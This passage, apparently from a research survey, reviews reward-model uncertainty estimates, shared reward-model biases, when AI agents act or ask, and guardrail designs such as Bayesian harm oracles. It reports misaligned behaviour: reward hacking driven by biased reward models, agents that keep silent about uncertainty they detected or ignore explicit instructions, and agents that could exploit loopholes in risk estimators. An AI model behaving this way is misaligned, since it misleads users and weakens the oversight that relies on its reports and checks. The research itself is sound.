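This λ sets the strength of the disagreement penalty and is separate from the one in reinforcement learning. Suppose four models give an answer 4 points and the fifth gives it 9. The average is 5 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the combined score is 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. If all five models give another answer 4.5, the variance is zero and its score stays at 4.5. The penalty therefore selects the second answer, even though the first has a higher average because one model overrates it.

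In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, overoptimisation did not appear with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but simple averaging still led to it when some labels were wrong. Compared with a typical single reward model, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to stop it entirely. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, and it made the result noticeably worse.

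With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble's members also grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on their average score, but only about 20% when the training penalised that variance. Without the penalty, the language model had been moving towards answers that some members overrated and others didn't, which an ensemble can detect.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and made their ensembles more varied. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

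On familiar comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with raters about summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Their scores diverged further after a language model was trained to score well on one of them. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore missed a lot of uncertainty, and an ensemble revealed some of it.

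The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and had a larger reward model compare the chosen summary with one from the unoptimised language model. The table shows how often the chosen summary won.

| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five models from separate pretraining runs | 90.0% |

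Separate pretraining gave more than twice the improvement of separate fine-tuning, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. It also takes much more computation, since pretraining accounts for most of the total.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In a helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning on an ensemble's scores, about half of the language model's answers were lists. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Every ensemble member gave these changes higher scores, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

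Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to where the members disagree, which is mostly on answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between the models change the rating. Optimisation pushes the language model far beyond that boundary, to answers unlike any the raters saw, and there all the members extend the same pattern. If longer summaries were slightly better in the data, every member may give a very long one an excellent score.

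A shared error can also mislead the people who test the system. When the researchers replaced their larger reward model with PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from the same preference data, they found more reward hacking, apparently because the larger reward model had shared some of the mistakes it was supposed to detect.

### Why the three results differ

Gleave and Irving measured how well disagreement among ensemble members tracked error across ordinary comparisons, whereas Coste and colleagues tested whether penalising that disagreement helped to choose among thousands of answers. A signal that is weak on average can still help with that choice if the members disagree about the few answers whose scores are far too high.

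The source of the errors probably matters more. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which doesn't favour any particular kind of answer and so is unlikely to give five models the same preference. Real raters can make systematic mistakes, such as taking length for quality. Coste and colleagues' design couldn't reveal such mistakes because it treated the 7-billion-parameter model's preferences as correct, including any preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each language model until it had roughly stopped improving, while Coste and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps, which may have left some errors unexploited.

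The result with real preferences is more relevant to deference. An ensemble can prompt a machine to ask when one reward model has gone wrong by accident, but not when all of them have learned the same mistake from people.

### RewardUQ and the current methods

These experiments used small models by present standards. In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

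- an ensemble of small networks that all read the output of one fixed language model
- an ensemble of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of a language model
- dropout, applied to a language model that training on preferences has adjusted directly
- a Laplace approximation on a single final layer

Because the two methods that adjust the whole model need more computation, the study tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Most of the reward models learned from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the final test used a separate benchmark.

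The study examined calibration in detail for two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. All four methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on both models. This is a good result, although the researchers had first discarded settings with a high ECE on other data. They also checked the upper and lower limits on each probability and found an error below 0.01. But this error counts only cases where the truth falls outside the limits, so a model that gave limits of 0% and 100% for every comparison would score perfectly.

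The study therefore ranked the methods by a second measure, which counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges of the two scores don't overlap. In its simplest form, the measure is the share of correct predictions that were confident minus the share of wrong predictions that were confident. A model that was confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones would score 0.2. The study's version also gives some weight to accuracy.

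The Laplace approximation performed best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on 26 million preference comparisons than when it was a general-purpose model.

This advice could conflict with what Eisenstein and colleagues found. Ensemble members that all use the output of one existing reward model are likely to inherit its biases, and their predictions have less room to differ than those of models from separate pretraining runs. Such an ensemble may rank higher on a benchmark and still miss the errors that optimisation later exploits.

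*RewardUQ* describes both smaller and larger models as overconfident, but in different senses. Smaller models gave most comparisons a probability near 50%, and on the few where they went well above or below it, they went slightly too far. As models grew, their ranking scores improved less and less. The study attributes this to greater overconfidence, in the sense that the ranges around larger models' scores more often failed to overlap when the prediction was wrong, but it didn't test that explanation separately. Larger models could have well-calibrated probabilities and still have ranges that are too narrow, as they would if disagreement shrinks with size for the reason Kirsch suggested.

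It also didn't test any of the estimates under optimisation, because the researchers wanted to measure the estimates' quality without the complications of reinforcement learning. But the optimizer's curse and the spread of lists appear only once something selects answers for their scores, so good calibration on a fixed set of comparisons can't rule them out.

### Biases that reward models share

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found that some of their biases were in the same direction. This limits what developers can gain by combining separately developed reward models, which would avoid much of the problem if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

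The researchers took questions with known answers and compared the scores that reward models gave to plain answers and to the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should give a wrong answer a higher score when it includes this phrase, but all five models tested gave the higher score to the wrong answer without it. When the researchers added the phrase only to the correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average.

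All five models also tended to agree with mistaken users. The researchers took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The second-worst, at 58.3%, was a fairly recent model.

Length bias varied more between models. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised a correct solution to a maths problem when the researchers padded it from about 170 words to nearly 480. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces an overall correlation between length and score from the first language models trained on human feedback to the present. One of the newer models that Fein and colleagues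 tested still gave longer answers somewhat higher scores across a general benchmark.

An ensemble of these five models might detect the length problem on maths questions, because their errors go in opposite directions. It would be less likely to detect the preference for confident answers, which they all have. Fein and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble. Three of the five models also share a training procedure, so the five are weaker evidence of a bias common to all reward models than five models trained in different ways would be.

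Some of these biases are easy to reduce. The researchers found the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguished hesitant answers from plain ones, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. This reduced the penalty for doubt and left accuracy on a general benchmark about the same. The technique failed on the bias toward agreeing with users, because it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

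Correcting a bias in a reward model can also make the model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer. It argues that reward models rely on several related superficial features, so suppressing one can shift optimisation to another.

The bias against doubt is a particular problem for the argument from uncertainty. A developer who trains an assistant on a reward model with this bias rewards it for sounding sure, including when it is wrong. Even if the assistant accurately estimated its own ignorance, this training would discourage it from telling its owner how uncertain it was.

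### Disagreement among people

A reward model may give two answers equal chances of being preferred because it hasn't learned which one people prefer, or because it has learned that people are evenly split. The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement among raters as random noise around one shared set of scores. Gleave and Irving thought this might explain another of their failed experiments, which collected labels on the comparisons where the model's probability was closest to 50%. Raters may have disagreed on many of those comparisons, so another label would have taught the model little.

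In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed disagreement between people by training language models to predict what share of them would prefer the second of two answers. The team had too few human votes per question, so they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, vote while playing randomly chosen characters.

Their best method needed only one vote per question. Training penalizes the model by the squared difference between the share it states and the vote, counted as 1 or 0. The model does best on average by stating the true share, as with Damani and colleagues' reward for honest confidence, so it can learn the share without seeing two votes on the same question. With the same total number of votes, 50,000 questions with one vote each produced better results than 5,000 questions with ten.

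For a model with 9 billion parameters, this method matched the majority 87% of the time, compared with 81% for temperature scaling applied to the untrained model. Its estimates were also closer to the simulated shares, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.084, but temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE, 0.083 against 0.088. An error of 0.076 still means the estimates were typically off by about 28 percentage points, though some of that is chance variation in the ten votes used to measure each share.

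Li and colleagues also tested their models on questions that three people had answered. The 9-billion-parameter model agreed with the majority 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 66% of the time. The study shows that a model can learn to predict how simulated people divide, but it has not yet shown that these predictions match how real people divide, because this test measured only agreement with the majority.

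An assistant can predict the division correctly without knowing what its own owner wants. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that she wants a trade newsletter deleted. The table shows three possible reasons for that estimate.

| Reason for the 50% | Would more data from other people help? | Would asking the owner help? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has seen few similar cases | Yes | Yes |
| Half of all owners firmly want it deleted and half firmly want it kept | Probably not | Yes |
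| The owner has no settled preference | No | No |

If owners are evenly split on a question, the members of an ensemble trained on data from many of them may all predict 50%. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero, so a machine that asks only when that uncertainty is high would not ask its owner, even though she could easily answer. The split is noise when predicting the preference of a randomly chosen person, but the machine could learn this owner's preference by asking. A machine that used total uncertainty would ask her.

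Asking one person is not enough when an action, such as turning the sky orange, affects many people who want different things. A well-calibrated model might correctly predict that 30% of people would object. But the off-switch game has only one human, so it doesn't determine whether the machine should go ahead despite those objections.

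## Studies of AI systems choosing whether to act or ask

Language models often answer questions even after identifying them as unanswerable in their reasoning. Several studies use tests and records of workplace use to examine whether AI systems that can act on their own decisions ask questions when they are uncertain.

### When a question is worth its price

Suppose a question costs the owner c in time and trouble, and a wrong action costs her a larger amount, w. If the machine is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. Asking is cheaper when

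p < 1 − c/w

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a machine with calibrated probabilities minimises its expected loss by asking when its chance of being right is below a threshold and acting when it is above. The rule covers the simple case in which all mistakes are equally bad and asking always settles the matter. The threshold is 75% if a mistake is four times as bad as asking, and 99.9% if it is 1,000 times as bad.

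They also prove that the expected loss rises with any constant bias in the machine's estimates. The same bias does more damage when more is at stake. With the 75% threshold, a machine that overstates its chance of success by 10 percentage points acts without asking until its true chance falls to 65%, where the expected loss from acting is 1.4 times the loss from asking. With the 99.9% threshold, it does so until its true chance falls to 89.9%, where the expected loss from acting is 101 times the loss from asking.

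### Eight models and recorded human decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether guests had cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. Most of the models also predicted whom people would save in a car accident. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or pass the decision to a human.

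In most runs, the model also received an accuracy figure. For loans, it might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, according to a simple statistical model. All eight models asked less often as this figure rose, but they differed greatly in how often they asked overall. The researchers fitted a line to each model's choices and calculated the accuracy at which the model would ask half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

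| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. No threshold is wrong in itself, because these prompts didn't say how bad a mistake would be. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to the larger GPT-5-mini would replace a system that mostly asks at 90% accuracy with one that mostly acts alone at 60%, and it couldn't learn this from the product's description.

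The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's own estimate from how often it asked. If a model asked 30% of the time both without a figure and when told the figure was 85%, they took its own estimate to be 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of comments.

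This inference assumes that a model treats its own private estimate like a number in the prompt, which the experiment didn't test. The accident dilemmas suggest that other things matter too. The six models that faced them asked at least 68% of the time, with or without the figure, so the subject alone may have been enough to make them ask. The study also counts asking as a complete solution, although a hotel manager can't know whether a guest will cancel either.

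### Using an uncertainty and having one

To test whether models could follow a specific threshold, the researchers told two of them that a mistake is four times as bad as asking, and let them reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the right choice for a 75% threshold. Every prompt included the accuracy figure.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
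| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first and third rows are not surprising, because the models couldn't have known the right threshold without the costs. The second row is more informative, because Qwen3.5-9B had everything it needed to calculate the answer but barely improved until it could also reason at length.

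DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the relative cost of a mistake, and check whether the result was above 1. With the standard wording of the costs, the fine-tuned model chose correctly in 100% of tests, including those about films, which it hadn't been trained on.

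When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% on the two datasets they checked. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model was doing. The tests used six cost ratios, from 2 to 50. A model that always gives a made-up figure near 80% acts on every case at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and asks about every case at ratios of 8 or more, where the threshold is at least 87.5%. Treating every case the same way is often right at those ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends most on the case, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

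The fine-tuned model had learned to use uncertainty estimates supplied to it, but it had no estimates of its own that distinguished one case from another. Training a model to follow the asking rule is fairly easy. The argument for deference also depends on the model producing the estimate used in the rule, and these results give no sign that training on the rule helps it do so.

### A robot that asks when several options remain

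Developers can get a more trustworthy uncertainty estimate by comparing a model's past confidence with what turned out to be right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model lists four possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.

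KnowNo decides whether to ask by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a list of plausible answers. For a target success rate of 85%, a simplified version works like this:

1. The developers collect 400 example situations and label the right option in each.
2. For each example, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high result means that the model was badly wrong.
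3. They sort the 400 results from lowest to highest and take the 341st, because 85% of 401, rounded up, is 341. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.9, or 10%.

If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 results. It has at least a 341/401, or 85%, chance of ranking no higher than 341st, and in that case the right option is on the list. If people answer correctly, the robot therefore ends up with the right plan at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the step at which the model gave the right option its lowest probability.

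This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A worse model produces longer lists and so asks more questions. In tests based on an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time with either of two language models. It needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. Without help, PaLM 2 chose correctly 62% of the time. The real robot completed the task in only 76% of trials, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the robot's ability to carry it out. In another experiment, where a robot sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials to reach a success rate of 74%.

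The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If 5% of instructions are dangerous and the robot confidently picks the wrong action for all of them, it can still meet a 90% target by doing well on the rest. KnowNo counts a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure, the same as a block placed on the wrong side of a bowl. The dangerous 5% matter most for accepting correction, and the robot would not ask about them.

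Some more recent designs don't use such a rule. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot that has asking the user as one of many tools, and its language model decides when to use it. The robot stores people's answers as standing preferences so that it doesn't repeat questions. This design is more flexible than KnowNo, but it has no guarantee and depends entirely on the model's judgement.

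### When new cases differ from old ones

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. Suppose developers calibrate a robot in an office kitchen and then move it to a hospital. If the language model assigns 98% probability to a wrong action there, the list contains only that action, and the robot carries it out without asking. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues write in *When Environments Shift* (2026) that conformal guarantees "collapse" after such a shift.

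A robust form of conformal prediction, which leaves a margin for differences between the expected environment and the real one, has been reported to keep simulated robots safe under several kinds of shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies a related method where the robot's own behaviour also changes over time. Both extensions are useful, but they concern how robots move around other agents rather than when they ask for help, and the margin doesn't protect against shifts larger than it allows for. Closer to KnowNo, *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model used for planning, but still assumes that the calibration scenarios and the new ones come from the same distribution.

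### Agents that find conflicting evidence

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle doubt that arises during a task. They chose research questions that the underlying language model confidently answered wrong from memory, so that a search was likely to turn up evidence against its answer. They then checked whether the agent noticed a conflict and, if its final answer was wrong, whether it told the user that the answer was uncertain.

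The agents often noticed conflicts. On one set of questions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 90% on a combined measure of how many conflicts it caught and how few it imagined, but its wrong final answers often mentioned no uncertainty. The agents usually came across the relevant answers in the first tenth of their work. Across combinations of agent and task, the share of wrong answers that came with a warning fell from about 38% where accuracy was lowest to under 10% where it was highest.

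That trend rests on few combinations, and the tasks differ in difficulty, so it doesn't prove that making an agent more accurate makes it less candid. On one set of questions, a prompt that told agents to name unresolved conflicts raised the share of wrong answers with a warning from 1.6% to 60.7% for an agent using GPT-5, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Much of the silence therefore comes from agents not reporting conflicts they can detect. But Sun and colleagues calculated this share only for wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to every answer would score perfectly.

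### Handing work over midway

A question at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already done the damage. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied a small language model that can stop partway through a task and hand it to a larger one. Because the larger model also makes mistakes, the threshold at the end of the small model's work becomes

q − c/w

where q is the helper's chance of being right. If a mistake costs four times as much as a handover and the helper is right 90% of the time, the small model should hand over below 65% rather than 75%.

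Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and asking have the same expected cost, errors in the model's estimate add to that cost at most w times the average gap between the estimated and the correct probability. He also ran a simulation in which some failing tasks produced the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failing tasks did so, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over 37% of tasks, down from 47%, even though it needed more help.

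He also ran a small real test with two coding models from the same family, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. A simple statistical model estimated the small model's chance of success from how uncertain the small model had been about each token so far. With the threshold for handing over set at a 50% chance of success, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated about as much text as the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned many failing attempts early.

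The uncertainty estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51, close to chance, near the start of a task to 0.76 at the end. A system saves the most work by handing over early, so the estimate was least reliable when it would have been most useful. This result comes from one run with one pair of small models, but any agent that has to ask before doing something irreversible would face the same problem.

When agents work in teams, a request for help may not reach a person. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs and raised 125 issues for the user. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, resolved 96 of them, and the user saw the other 29. Many of the 96 were routine, such as temporary network errors, and the user probably preferred not to see them. But people get a chance to correct the team only when the agent in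 between recognises which issues matter.

### Records of coding agents at work

Coding agents provide the largest record of systems that can act or ask. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. These sessions contained 761 million calls to a language model, or nearly 60 per session. Almost every call led to an action, such as running a command, and users gave instructions only occasionally. An agent therefore has dozens of chances per session to act when it could have asked.

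Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were more likely to let it run without approving each action. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

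Agents ask much less often in independent data than in Anthropic's figures. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to the result after about 46%. The gap with Anthropic's figures surprised Baumann and colleagues. They seem to have counted uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text, and their developers are early adopters working on public projects. The true rate could be well above 3%, but users clearly correct agents far more often than agents ask for clarification.

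Baumann and colleagues also found that presenting a plan works like a question. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish planning and start work, although this step made up only 0.1% of all actions. Many users evidently waited to see the plan, then stopped the agent before it changed anything.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Some of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 27% of episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, the request had left out something important and the agent had made a plausible guess, for example by building an endlessly scrolling page for someone who wanted separate numbered pages. The agent could probably have avoided many of these mistakes by asking a question.

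Asking a question would have helped less in the largest group of episodes, the 38% in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. Tang and colleagues attribute about three quarters of these to the agent simply failing to follow the instruction. The developer had already said what they wanted, so the agent had nothing to ask. In some cases, the agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop. A language model assigned the causes and agreed with human experts 72% of the time, so the proportions are approximate.

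Tests with known answers support the view that agents ask too little when they decide for themselves whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) finds that coding agents that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions, and it improves on them by using a separate procedure to look for decisions that need the user's input. The timing of questions also mattered in *SWE-Clar* (2026), which gave two models 100 software projects each, with incomplete requirements. When the agents had to ask all their questions before writing code, they completed 30 and 29 projects that they failed when they could keep asking as they worked. The reverse happened with seven and three projects. An agent that asks midway also has to revise what it has already built, and these agents often seem not to have done so properly.

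### What usage records can't show

Nearly everything in these records is low-stakes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of about a million were irreversible, or roughly 8,000. If an agent wrongly went ahead with one irreversible action in 10,000, those 8,000 would include fewer than one such mistake on average. Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of episodes wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust rather than doing irreversible damage, but they could count only failures that a developer noticed and complained about. Baumann and colleagues also miss many sessions in which the user gave up and discarded the work.

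The records also don't include the questions that an agent should have asked and didn't, unless someone later objected. They don't show what would have happened if the agent had carried on instead of asking. Both are needed to calculate how well an agent's questions match its mistakes, so nobody can do that from these records alone.

Logs also don't show why an agent paused. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and complex tasks usually leave more choices open. Claude Code could therefore ask more often on complex tasks because it has learned that certain kinds of requests call for a question, without estimating its own chance of being wrong. Some of its pauses may also come from the product's planning mode, which encourages them.

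A habit of this kind is still useful, and on familiar tasks the user may never notice the difference between it and a good estimate of uncertainty. The difference would matter on a task unlike any in training. An agent that could estimate its own ignorance well would still have a reason to stop, but an agent with only the habit would stop only if the task happened to resemble one that had called for a question before. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the request the same and change how likely the agent is to be right about it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju came close by changing the accuracy figure in the prompt, but that tests how a model responds to a number it has read rather than to its own uncertainty.

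## Designs that keep deference when the estimate is wrong

A machine with unreliable uncertainty estimates might still defer at the right times if it gave unlikely dangers more weight than those estimates suggest, or if its deference did not depend on them at all. Researchers have formally proposed designs of both kinds, most of them with proofs.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised learner that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. It works like this:

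1. The machine gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable hypotheses, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%.
3. It rates each plan by the reward the plan would earn under the worst of these hypotheses, and prefers the plan with the highest rating.
4. If the mentor looks likely to do much better than that, or if every plan might turn out to be worthless, the mentor chooses the next action.

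Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For each such event, there is a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the machine observes beforehand can distinguish this hypothesis from the truth, so the ratio between their probabilities, c, never changes. If β is high enough to keep the hypothesis in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the machine chooses another plan or asks. The probability that it never causes the event first without the mentor is at least

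1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the probability the machine initially gave to the truth.

Designers don't have to tell the machine which events are bad. For example, the theorem could cover disabling an off switch that nobody has ever disabled. But the required caution can be extreme. If c is one in 1,000 and w is one in 100, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period under the mentor's control could raise w considerably. It couldn't raise c, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until the event happens.

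The theorem also requires the truth to be among the machine's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world that a computer program could simulate, which makes this requirement easy to accept but makes the calculation intractable. A practical version would have to approximate it, perhaps by using the most pessimistic member of an ensemble, but that wouldn't protect against a mistake every member has learned.

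Such a machine is also reluctant to be the first to do anything, even something helpful. The guarantee stops covering an event once the mentor has caused it. The probability that the machine asks the mentor a question tends to zero over time. This decline is less worrying than the loss of deference Yudkowsky predicts, because the guarantee about unprecedented events covers the machine's whole lifetime.

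### Limits on the chance of harm

The same idea can protect people from an AI system that has no uncertainty estimate of its own. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action and blocks actions above a threshold. The estimate draws on several hypotheses, one of which is assumed to be correct, but we don't know which. If the correct hypothesis predicts harm and most of the others don't, averaging their predictions can hide the danger. It is safer to use the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis that is still plausible.

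Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Share of the probability held by itself and all likelier theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 10% |

The average prediction is 6.1%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action with a 10% threshold. The cautious guardrail keeps every theory whose share in the last column is at least α, and uses the highest chance of harm among them. It keeps all three theories and blocks the action if α is 5%, but drops the third theory and allows the action if α is 20%.

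Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest remaining prediction is never below the true chance of harm. If the three theories started out equally likely and δ is 5%, α must be below about 1.7%.

They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The guardrail blocked nearly everything when α was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when α was close to one. At high values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of many actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its estimates for the most dangerous actions were therefore poor despite a good overall record, even though the true payout rule was always one of the 1,024 that the system considered.

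The theorem assumes exact Bayesian probabilities, but the researchers expect to estimate them with a neural network. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, and ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the risk check will tend to find plans whose risk the network underestimates, just as an agent trained against a reward model tends to find answers that the model overrates.

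*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, called Scientist AI, for the predictor itself. Its training data distinguish established facts from claims somebody made. Training moves its answers towards the probabilities Bayes' rule would give, and never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. The aim is a predictor that has no goals of its own and so has no reason to understate a risk.

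The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, at most one in 10,000 predictors would be dangerous after training. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

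This addresses deception more than error. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures danger against the ideal Bayesian probabilities, which may also miss a hazard. Its separate argument for accuracy assumes that the trained network approaches those probabilities, but the paper acknowledges that any network with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. Those rare questions could be the important ones for deciding when to block an action or ask a person.

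### Ranges of probability and options people can't compare

A machine could also use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an assistant should delete an email without asking only if the chance that its owner wants it deleted is above 75%. If its evidence supports anything from 40% to 95%, it would ask under a cautious rule. This works if the range contains the correct probability, so a learned range can fail the same way a learned estimate can. Neth observed that an aversion to this kind of ambiguity can also make a machine avoid useful information.

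In response to the suggestion that machines should use sets of probabilities, Benavoli and colleagues distinguish how precisely a machine learns from how precisely it represents preferences, and their own proposal concerns the latter. People often care about several things at once and can't say which of two options is better overall, but they usually have to pick one when they provide data for training reward models.

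Forced choices can make a rational person look error-prone. Suppose a woman compares two flats. The first is better by 5 points for space and worse by 4 for quiet. She gives space and quiet an average weight of 0.5 each, but the weight on space varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first flat's average advantage is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so she picks it about 71% of the time. A machine that assumes her weights are fixed will wrongly treat the other 29% of her choices as mistakes, which will give it a reason to discount her objections.

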